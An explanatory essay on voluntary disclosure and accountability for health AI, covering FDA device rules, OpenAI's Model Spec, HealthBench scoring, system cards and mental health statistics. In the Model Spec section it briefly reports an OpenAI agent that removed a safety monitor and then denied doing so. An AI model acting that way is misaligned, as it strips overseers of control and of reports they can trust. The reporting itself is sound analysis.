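# Voluntary transparency by AI companies and accountability in health and other high-stakes uses

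## Transparency, accountability and oversight of AI in health

Hospitals, doctors and patients use artificial intelligence (AI) to spot illness early, interpret scans, choose treatments and answer medical questions. The companies that build these systems often publish test results, explain their design choices and invite outside criticism. In many cases no law requires this, and the information they publish is then called voluntary disclosure. People disagree about how far such disclosure makes a company answerable for what its system does to patients.

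A hospital might be deciding whether to buy a tool that analyses patients' records and alerts a nurse when sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looks likely. The maker's website might give only one figure, 90% accuracy, meaning the share of patients whom the tool classifies correctly. If 20 of every 1,000 patients on the wards develop sepsis, a tool that catches 16 of them and raises a false alarm for one in ten of the other 980 would classify 898 patients correctly, or about 90%. A tool that never raises an alarm would be useless, but it would classify 980 patients correctly, or 98%.

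Even if the figure is true, the hospital does not know how many cases the tool misses or how many false alarms the nurses will have to answer (98 in this example, against 16 real ones). It also does not know whether the patients in the test resembled its own, or whether the alerts came before the doctors had begun treatment. To find out, it has to ask someone and get an answer.

### What accountability requires

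In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defined accountability narrowly because he thought political use had turned the word into "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, court, audit office or professional association. Bovens had European public institutions in mind, but his definition also applies fairly easily to companies because the forum need not be the actor's superior.

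Publishing the sepsis figure falls short of this definition in almost every respect. The maker has put the figure where anyone can find it, whereas Bovens requires an explanation directed at a specific forum by an actor who feels obliged to give it. The maker also chose the measure, the wording and the timing, and can take the page down tomorrow. Acting voluntarily does not in itself rule out accountability, since Bovens accepts obligations that an actor imposes on itself, such as voluntary audits. A company that promised its customers a yearly audit, by an auditor free to ask for anything, would come much closer to accountability than one that posts a number.

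Another problem is that the figure describes the software, while the company needs to explain its own conduct: which tests it ran, which results it left out, why it chose its alarm threshold, and what it changed after a customer reported missed cases.

The hospital can send questions to the sales department, but nobody there has to reply. If it judges the evidence thin, it can buy from someone else. That is real power, maybe the strongest in this case, but it comes from the hospital's budget and would exist without the web page. It probably weakens once staff have built their routines around the tool, and a patient on the ward has none of it. Bovens treats the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, as the difference between being held to account and the "non-committal provision of information". The posted figure supplies only the information, which is one part of accountability.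 Bovens accordingly calls transparency a prerequisite for accountability but denies that it is enough.

Defenders of voluntary disclosure could fairly argue that publication might create its own accountability forum, since journalists and researchers can test a published figure and a company may fear the embarrassment of failing their tests. Bovens deliberately wrote "consequences" rather than "sanctions", and he counts bad publicity among them. He also points to ombudsmen, who in many countries secure redress without being able to punish anyone.

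Bovens left open whether public reporting by government agencies counts as accountability, because readers often lack any means of judging and sanctioning. His most suggestive evidence comes from the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where inspectors put their reports on individual schools online. He found little sign that many parents acted on the reports, yet head teachers felt increasingly obliged to account for themselves in public. Publication may therefore change the behaviour of the people it reports on even when few readers act. But an inspectorate wrote those reports, using benchmarks that allowed comparison between schools, whereas the sepsis company wrote its own.

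Even a forum determined to hold someone accountable must first find the right actor, a difficulty that Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One alert on a hospital ward may involve the developer of a general AI model, the company that built a product on it, the hospital that installed the product and the doctor who acted or failed to act. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers were lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, in October 2026 over devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University,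 told the trade outlet MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, which in her experience is "not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the products and use them responsibly.

### Who discloses to whom, and who runs the test

Whether the law requires a disclosure does not determine who can read it. The sepsis figure was disclosed voluntarily and is public. A company applying to FDA for permission to sell a device must submit evidence, but the agency can withhold trade secrets in the file from the public. The law also requires some disclosure to users. Devices need labelling with directions for use, and since January 2025 US rules have required certified health-record software to make 31 facts about a predictive tool available.

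A company can also volunteer information to a regulator without making it public. FDA has floated this for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. A device maker that builds on another company's model may not know how it works, which leaves FDA without that information too. Under the proposal, MedTech Dive reports, the model's developer could choose to submit a "master file" that FDA would keep confidential. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compares this to an arrangement for drugs, where a gel capsule manufacturer may not want to share its recipe with the drug companies that buy the capsule, but FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug.

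If the FDA adopts the idea, it could know a lot about the model underlying a hospital's tool while the hospital knows nothing about it. Conversely, a chatbot company can publish a long account of its health tests that no authority has to read.

Who runs a test matters as much as who sees the result. A company that tests its own product chooses the patients, the measure and which results to publish. A contractor may bring skill and a new perspective, but the company chooses and pays the contractor and can reserve the right to block publication. A university group or a hospital that tries the tool on its own patients has no obligation to the company, though it still needs access to the product and cannot require the company to fix it. Contractors, university groups and hospitals are all outside evaluators, meaning people or organisations that test the system and report the results but are not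 employed by the company.

Independent oversight is scrutiny by a body that the company neither chooses nor controls, and that can compel information or action. The words "independently tested" on a website could truthfully describe a contractor's report, a university study or a regulator's review, so a buyer has to ask who picked the tester, who paid, who held the data and who could have stopped publication.

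### What makes a use high-stakes

These issues would matter little for an app that recommends restaurants. A use of AI is high-stakes when an error can do serious harm, the harm is hard to reverse, and the person affected can hardly detect the error. Sepsis detection meets all three conditions.

Detection, meaning whether users can tell that a product has failed, is the condition that bears most directly on disclosure. A diner who follows a bad restaurant recommendation finds out during the meal. A sepsis patient for whom no alarm sounded knows only that they got worse, which can happen with or without the software. The fault shows up only in counts over hundreds or thousands of patients, and the hospital or the maker holds those counts. In most markets, customers notice a bad product and stop buying it. Patients cannot notice this kind of fault, so published evidence has to take the place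 of experience, and it matters a great deal whether anyone has checked that evidence.

Review by a professional is a weaker safeguard when time is short. FDA's guidance on programs that advise health professionals, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), covers automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. This bias produces errors of commission, where a doctor follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where nobody acts because no prompt appeared. For example, a nurse who trusts a sepsis alarm may look less closely at patients when it doesn't sound. FDA expects both kinds of error to be more common in urgent situations, because the user has no time to weigh other information.

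### Which health software FDA reviews

Under US law a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. In 2016 Congress took some software out of that definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. For software that advises professionals, the exclusion has four conditions, and a program must meet every one of them to fall outside device review:

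1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, which FDA takes to exclude software that replaces or directs the professional's judgement.
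4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's January 2026 guidance gives the agency's non-binding interpretation of these conditions, with examples. Software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and sounds an alarm is a device. So is software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings. The hospital's warning tool therefore falls under FDA review, and a buyer who finds only an accuracy figure on the website should ask whether FDA has authorised the product.

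A small change in what a program does can determine whether FDA oversees it as a medical device. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to oversee the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because FDA treats the stream as a pattern, whereas it treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information. A program that gives a doctor a list of approved asthma drugs suited to the patient can fall outside the device rules if the doctor can see the basis for the list.

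Under that proviso, whether software counts as a device depends partly on what its developer discloses. FDA recommends that developers give clinicians a plain-language account of how they built and validated the algorithm, what data they used, how it performed in clinical studies and what information is missing for the patient at hand. One of the agency's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Although the decision is not urgent and the doctor has time to think, FDA still classes the tool as a device because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it considers, whether the developer kept the validation data separate from the development data, or which variables drove the recommendation.

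If the maker had disclosed these things adequately, the same software could have avoided device review. Under US rules, then, disclosure to clinicians can already replace agency review, at least where decisions are not urgent. This approach assumes that a doctor with enough information and time will catch bad advice.

Critics of FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA replaced the 2022 guidance with a revised version in 2026.

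The exclusion covers only advice to professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, and FDA's examples include a calculator that works out a diabetic patient's insulin dose. In practice, FDA does not regulate much consumer software because of a separate policy, *General Wellness* (2026), which applies to products that are intended only for general wellness and pose a low risk to safety. Whether an app qualifies depends largely on the claims made for it. An app marketed to help manage stress qualifies, but one marketed to help treat an anxiety disorder does not. FDA also accepts an intermediate claim, that an app that tracks sleep and exercise, "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety".

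The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes two ways software can legally avoid FDA review. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to disease is not legally a device. Software that links lifestyle to the risk or burden of a chronic disease falls under enforcement discretion, which means FDA chooses not to apply its rules. Users see no difference between the two. Neither route certifies a product, and FDA warns that a product's inclusion in the policy does not establish that it is safe or effective.

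General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are also currently outside FDA's purview, MedTech Dive reports. This is probably because the legal definition of a medical device depends on intended use, and a company can sell a general assistant without naming a medical purpose, even if people ask it about their symptoms. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that in one survey, nearly a quarter of people who used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had used one for mental health. Agnew also said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

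By the autumn of 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none of them used generative AI. A pilot programme exempts some companies from authorisation before sale while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Most other generative tools in medicine stick to jobs, such as administration, that do not trigger device rules, which the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman described to MedTech Dive as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

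FDA asked for advice on these issues in August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which changes no policy. The agency took comments until 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and device companies sent hundreds. One idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects FDA to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". If she is right, what companies choose to reveal will matter for products that go through device review as well as for those that don't.

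### Four views of voluntary disclosure

Some argue that voluntary disclosure is enough, because hospitals, clinicians and competitors can read what a company publishes and act on it. Others argue that it works when outside evaluators can access the system and check the company's account of it. Advocates of legal duties respond that neither publication nor outside testing will last unless the law backs them and a regulator can act on the findings. Sceptics doubt that disclosure changes much, because the people who read it seldom have the power to change a company's behaviour.

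## What companies publish and whom they invite to criticise it

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has used almost every form of voluntary disclosure in its health work. It publishes the rules it wants its models to follow, the results of its own tests, test cases that anyone can reuse, and estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. It also asks a network of clinicians to criticise the models' answers. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so outsiders who want to know how ChatGPT handles health questions depend heavily on this material. They can check some of these disclosures much more fully than others.

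### Published reasoning: the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company first released it in 2024 and has revised it many times. It contains a few hard rules and a larger number of defaults. Users and the developers who build on the models can override the defaults but not the hard rules. Under an early version, if a user complained of feeling dizzy, the model was supposed to explain common causes, such as dehydration or low blood pressure, and suggest seeing a health professional, but not attempt a diagnosis.

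OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "a transparency and accountability tool", because a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". This is reasonable. Suppose ChatGPT tells the dizzy user that she has an inner-ear infection. She can point to the published rule that the model broke. If the rule weren't public, OpenAI could reply that it had intended that answer.

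OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argued that its models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules and asked the public where they disagreed with the new balance. Microsoft had published its own rulebook the month before.

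Within a week, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had taken up the invitation and compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec line by line. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he noted that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects, the unintended consequences of a model's actions on someone's behalf, from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. He also complained that many of the new worked examples have obvious answers and so teach nothing about hard cases. He needed no special access because OpenAI publishes each version and lists the changes.

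His method examines the text, though, which describes intentions. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and it concedes that the models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Training can lag behind a revision, or accidentally teach the opposite of what a rule requires. The Spec also covers only the model, while a patient uses a product that includes memory, monitoring and other layers. Nor can reading the Spec show what a model has done. Constantin reports that a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

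To narrow the gap, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios called Model Spec Evals in March 2026, with a chart showing how well successive models complied with each part of the Model Spec. OpenAI says that many revisions began with public feedback. But it chooses which criticisms to act on, and a doctor who objects to a rule about medical advice cannot require a reply. In Bovens's terms, the company has explained itself to the public without giving any particular forum the right to question it.

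### Released test sets and how rubric scoring works

A company can also publish the test itself. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations about health, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some of the conversations came from software and others from people trying to make models fail. Many older medical benchmarks relied on multiple-choice questions. Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford group that evaluates medical AI, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Fierce Healthcare that models were scoring close to 100% on those.

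Open questions have no answer key, so HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that physicians wrote for the conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria. Each criterion adds points for something a good answer should contain or subtracts points for something it should not (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). A second AI model decides which criteria the answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

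In an invented example, a user writes that her 68-year-old father has had a tight chest and an aching left arm for half an hour, and asks whether he should lie down. Answer A is short and tells her to call an ambulance because this may be a heart attack. Answer B is longer and more informative, but advises ringing his doctor in the morning.

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
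| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Explains that the symptoms may mean a heart attack | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Lists signs that he is getting worse | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Asks about heart disease and medicines | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Advises waiting until morning | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Total | 25 | 18 | 7 |

The positive points add up to 25, so Answer A scores 18/25 (72%) and Answer B scores 7/25 (28%). The ranking is right, but Answer B's low score depends heavily on the last criterion. Its advice could kill the patient, yet it would have scored 15/25 (60%) if the physician who wrote this rubric had not thought to penalise delay.

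That weakness arises because points on some criteria can make up for failures on others. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark, calls HealthBench's scoring "compensatory" and uses a threshold instead. *GAPS* (2025) argues that people set the weights without a transparent rationale for ranking one element above another, and that nothing formally ties a criterion to the strength of the medical evidence behind it. In the example, nobody could say why calling an ambulance should earn 10 points rather than 20, although the choice changes both scores.

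The automated grader is another possible source of error. OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its verdicts with those of physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. This is reassuring about the grader, but it also means the scores are uncertain where physicians disagree.

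Critics can make these objections in such detail because OpenAI published the conversations and the criteria. Outsiders can also run the test themselves. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* applied it to a medical assistant, and *InclusionMed* (2026) used HealthBench Professional, a later version with 525 cases that covers questions clinicians ask. Justin Norden, who runs the health AI company Qualified Health, told Fierce Healthcare that this kind of release was exciting because others could verify results and use the test for their own work.

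Some facts about HealthBench are still hard to find. *ClinConsensus* lists its mix of languages and its split between professional and lay conversations as "not reported", because it could not confirm either from the HealthBench paper or the public release. The mix of languages would matter to a hospital in Lyon that wants to know how a model handles questions in French.

OpenAI also decided what its test would measure before anyone else could run it. It launched HealthBench Professional in April 2026, and its own product for clinicians, running GPT-5.4, came first with 59.0. The same model outside that product scored 48.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, notes that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its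 own models on it. About a third of the cases came from red teaming, in which physicians deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times more often than they otherwise would. This makes the test better at separating strong models from weak ones, but a poor guide to how often an ordinary question gets a bad answer. Researchers who want to know something else about a product have to write new cases, as the team that studied ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency did.

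### Model cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card in 2019. It was a short document to accompany every released model, stating what the model was for, what data its makers had tested it on, how well it worked for different groups of people, and where people shouldn't use it. One of their two examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs, with separate error rates by age and gender. The card was meant to keep buyers from assuming that a single average, like the 90% on the sepsis company's website, described how well a model would work for everyone.

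When developers release large models, they now publish longer documents, called system cards, that report safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a model that the company released to all ChatGPT users, including free users, in May 2026. Its short health section reports scores on HealthBench and its variants.

It also includes an admission that longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric's positive criteria, so a company could raise its score just by making its model wordier. In the invented example, Answer A could gain another seven points by adding a list of warning signs and a question about medicines. OpenAI therefore began to adjust its scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, answers of 2,000 characters keep their score, and every further 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 40.7 with answers that averaged 2,775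 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score by about 2.3 points, to 38.4.

The corrected scores show modest gains. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 5.5 points higher than the previous model, GPT-5.3 Instant, on HealthBench Professional, but only 1.8 points higher on the main HealthBench test. Its score stayed flat on HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that several physicians agreed on. The last four Instant models scored 37.6, 35.7, 32.9 and 38.4 on HealthBench Professional, so most of the 5.5-point gain reversed the declines of the two models in between. On the hardest part of HealthBench, GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly below the model from two releases earlier, 22.9 against 23.3. Readers can see this because OpenAI published the older scores next to the new ones.

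OpenAI also published some unfavourable results. The model did significantly worse than its predecessor at withholding gore and disallowed sexual content. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of its messages that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 92.4% to 91.3%, and in conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot it fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. OpenAI found that the fall for emotional reliance was not statistically significant. It also reported no increase in undesirable responses when it tested the model with live users, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

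Outsiders can rerun the HealthBench part of the card, but not the self-harm part. OpenAI wrote the simulated users, the policy and the grading, and the card omits the number of conversations used to calculate the percentages. Readers also cannot use the 91.3% figure to estimate the risk to real users. OpenAI warns that it built its standard safety tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. Readers can use a system card to compare one model with the next, but not to work out how often either harms people.

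### OpenAI's June 2026 account of its health tests

OpenAI made a broader case for the same model in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, published on 18 June 2026. The company reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, including what their laboratory results mean and how to deal with an insurer. As evidence that they now get better answers, it cites rubric scores, a comparison with physicians, and a measurement of live traffic.

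OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well on the rubric tests as the company's slower, more expensive models, and substantially better than GPT-5.3 Instant. Both claims may well be accurate, but the system card suggests that the comparison with GPT-5.3 Instant is flattering, at least on HealthBench Professional.

OpenAI also had physicians write answers to what it calls representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet search but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in total for accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and the older models. It also missed fewer red flags, asked for missing context more often, and tailored its advice better to local healthcare. The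 Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports, based on one of the charts, that the model led on all five criteria and reached 89.9% on instruction following.

This is a better design than a rubric alone, because human experts judged whole answers and had a human standard to compare them with. But OpenAI does not explain how it chose the conversations or say whether the panel could tell which answers a machine had written. It has not published the answers either, so outsiders cannot have other doctors rate them.

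A sample of this size also provides little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the 3,500 responses were divided evenly among the physicians and four models, 700 each. If one in every 1,000 of a model's responses were dangerous, there would be about an even chance that its 700 included none. Yet if 230 million people each asked that model one question a week, it would give about 230,000 of them dangerous advice each week. A model could have this problem even if it were better than doctors on average.

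OpenAI's third kind of evidence comes from live traffic, where such failures would show up. The company runs automated monitors, designed to protect privacy, over billions of health messages a week. It reports that the share of responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months.

OpenAI does not give the share of responses flagged before or after the fall. A 71% fall could be from 1% to 0.29% or from 10% to 2.9%, which would leave either 2.9 million or 29 million flagged responses in every billion. OpenAI must have known both rates to calculate the percentage, but it left out these more informative numbers. It may have a decent reason, such as doubt about how well the monitor measures the absolute rate, but it doesn't give one.

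Even with both rates, a reader would need to know how often the monitor flags a correct answer and how often it passes a wrong one. A mistaken date in the history of a vaccine and a tenfold error in a child's dose might each count as one flagged problem. The figure could also fall because people asked easier questions in June than in April, or because OpenAI changed the monitor. None of this makes the 71% false, and a real improvement of about that size is plausible after a change of model, but a patient can't use it to judge how likely the next answer is to be wrong. The Decoder, summarising the post, wrote that the rate of incorrect health statements had dropped by 71%, although the figure counts responses the monitor flagged, which may not all have been wrong.

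A more recent result has a similar gap. In November 2026, OpenAI launched agents that work through electronic health records on a doctor's behalf, and reviewers rated 99% of the work clinically safe across 325 tasks, according to Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*. If that means about three tasks were unsafe, the true rate of unsafe work could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.7%. A clinic that gives the agents 1,000 messages a week would want to know whether to expect two unsafe results or 27, and what went wrong in the three unsafe tasks.

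### Figures on real use and harm

OpenAI had already published absolute figures on an even more sensitive subject, its users' mental health. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot emotionally, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the first two groups at 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

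To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and searched real conversations for matches. OpenAI says such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the result a lot, and that a detector sensitive enough to find most of them will also flag people who are fine. If the detector wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 unaffected users, that alone would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 people. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI gives neither error rate in its post and warns that the estimates may change materially.

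The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. They count users in distress, but many people were already in distress before they opened the app. Platformer points out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, and asks how far chatbots trigger or worsen such conditions.

OpenAI's main claim in the post was that it had improved the way ChatGPT responds to these people. After an update on 3 October, it estimated, the model gave responses that fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often. Several measurements lay behind this, and they used different comparisons:

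| Subject | Fall in substandard responses in live traffic, against GPT-5 as of August | Fall in undesired responses as judged by clinicians, against the older GPT-4o | Responses meeting OpenAI's standards in automated tests, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

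All nine figures point in the same direction, which gives them some weight. But the headline used the live-traffic estimates, which are larger than the clinicians' and, like the later 71% figure, come without a starting rate. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. This much disagreement is probably unavoidable on a question as hard as what to tell someone who thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts, but it makes "desired behaviour" a less solid standard than a percentage suggests.

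Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021 and left in late 2024, responded the next day in the *New York Times*. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would allow erotic content for adults. "People deserve more than just a company's word that it has addressed safety issues," Adler wrote, as quoted in Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*. "In other words: Prove it." He called the new figures a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had left out the rates for earlier months.

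Adler's complaint is slightly wrong, because OpenAI did compare the model's responses with those from August. But it did not show whether the number of users in crisis had risen or fallen. Outsiders also could not see the conversations, the detector or the clinicians' individual ratings, so they could do little to check the 65% figure beyond trying a few prompts themselves.

In the version of the essay that DT Next published as *Moral hazard*, he proposed a regular report on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems. A series would be harder to distort than a single post, because a company that stopped reporting a number after a bad quarter would attract attention. Georgetown Law (2025) similarly criticised "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics" and asked whether the clinicians' evaluations would become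 public. OpenAI has cautioned that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, because its methods keep changing. The reports would therefore have to keep one method fixed for a while, or give each result under both the old method and the new.

Before the October post, Adler had written that companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company", a passage Raicu quotes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The post partly supports his claim, since its subtitle announces the 65% to 80% improvement. But newspapers also learned from it that more than a million people a week may be discussing suicide with ChatGPT, which is hard to see as advertising. No outsider could have estimated that number even roughly, because only OpenAI holds the conversations.

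### Panels of clinicians

Clinicians contributed to nearly all of these publications. OpenAI's network includes more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who work in 49 languages and 26 specialties. By June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses. They look for answers that miss important context, sound too confident or fail to send someone to a doctor soon enough, and their comments become rubrics. For the mental health work, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal responses, rated the models or advised on the approach.

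The reported size of the network varies with what OpenAI counts. It cited 262 physicians for HealthBench in May 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported more than 90 physicians in 30 countries for mental health that September, and in October OpenAI reported nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. None of these totals measures how much influence the members have. A reader would learn more from one example of a launch that OpenAI delayed because the clinicians objected, or of advice that it rejected.

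The members of OpenAI's panel are probably the best-informed critics of ChatGPT's medical answers. They see far more of those answers than any university group does, they can recognise a missed red flag, and they can get a fault fixed before it reaches the public. But OpenAI chooses the questions they answer, and the public learns their views from OpenAI's summaries. If a psychiatrist on the panel believed that the October update had made things worse for some patients, the published averages would not show it.

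Other companies have involved outside experts differently. DeepMind Health, the former medical arm of Google's AI company DeepMind, appointed a review panel that published its own annual reports. Some companies give access to an outside evaluator with its own staff and methods, such as the non-profit laboratory Transluce. The members of OpenAI's network are more like expert consultants. They improve the product and lend the company's claims some credibility, but sceptics cannot hear from them directly.

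OpenAI has given up some control over one form of transparency by releasing the HealthBench test set, since anyone can run it and publish results the company dislikes.

| Form | What it reveals | Who can verify it | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasoning, such as the Model Spec | How the company wants its models to behave, and why | Anyone can compare versions of the text; finding out whether a model complies takes separate tests | The company |
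| Model cards and system cards | A model's purpose, test scores and known weaknesses at release | Outsiders for tests that are public; only the company for private ones | The company |
| Company-run evaluations | Summary scores, comparisons with physicians and percentage changes | The company and any reviewers it admits | The company |
| Released test sets, such as HealthBench | The test cases and scoring criteria | Anyone with access to the model under test | The company for the test; outsiders for their own results |
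| Figures on real use and harm | Estimated shares of users in distress or of responses with problems | Only the company, which holds the conversations | The company |
| Panels of clinicians | Who reviews the answers, how many they review and their average ratings | Panel members, for the answers they see | The company, unless it gives the panel the right to publish |

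## The case for leaving disclosure to companies

Companies decide most of what the public learns about their health AI, and some people think they should. Supporters argue that developers know more about their systems than any official could, and can publish results sooner than an agency can write a rule. They add that customers can refuse to buy from a company that hides things. This case doesn't depend on companies being unusually honest.

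One argument for leaving disclosure to companies is that they know more than regulators about what they can measure and when a measure needs correcting. A legislature would probably not have thought to order OpenAI to publish the share of its users who show signs of psychosis, because outsiders had little reason to think the company could estimate it. When OpenAI found that longer answers scored higher on HealthBench, it adjusted its scoring. If a regulation had required the original scoring method in 2025, companies might still be reporting inflated scores while they waited for the agency to amend the rule.

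Agencies are slow to regulate AI. In January 2024 the US health department published a rule requiring vendors of hospital record software to disclose facts about their predictive tools. The requirement began in January 2025, the department proposed to withdraw it that December, and the withdrawal takes effect on 28 December 2026. In October 2026 the FDA was still collecting comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. Between May 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench, added a version for clinicians' questions and published scores for several generations of models, though a company can stop publishing just as quickly.

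Buyers can also request more useful information than a general rule would require. A children's hospital wants to know how a sepsis tool performs on children, and it can make the sale depend on the answer. The vendor then has to persuade the hospital, whereas it may fill in a compulsory form as briefly as the law allows. This works much better for hospitals than for the millions of people who ask a free chatbot about their symptoms, who sign no contract and have nobody to question.

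### Public tests instead of slow review

Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor who builds and evaluates medical AI at the University of California, Berkeley, made part of this case to a US House committee in December 2025. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (Obermeyer, 2025), he credited much of AI's recent progress to public benchmarks such as ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and MMLU, an exam for language models. He argued that these benchmarks kept developers honest and made them compete hard because anyone could use them to compare new models.

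He contrasted this with the FDA, which has to apply a law written for physical devices to software. He said an application costs nearly $1 million in consultants and experts and takes months or years. His team trained a system to predict sudden cardiac death from an electrocardiogram. More than 300,000 Americans die this way each year, while two-thirds of the defibrillators that surgeons implant to prevent such deaths never fire. To get the system approved, his laboratory would have to form a company just to raise the money, which would work against releasing the model openly.

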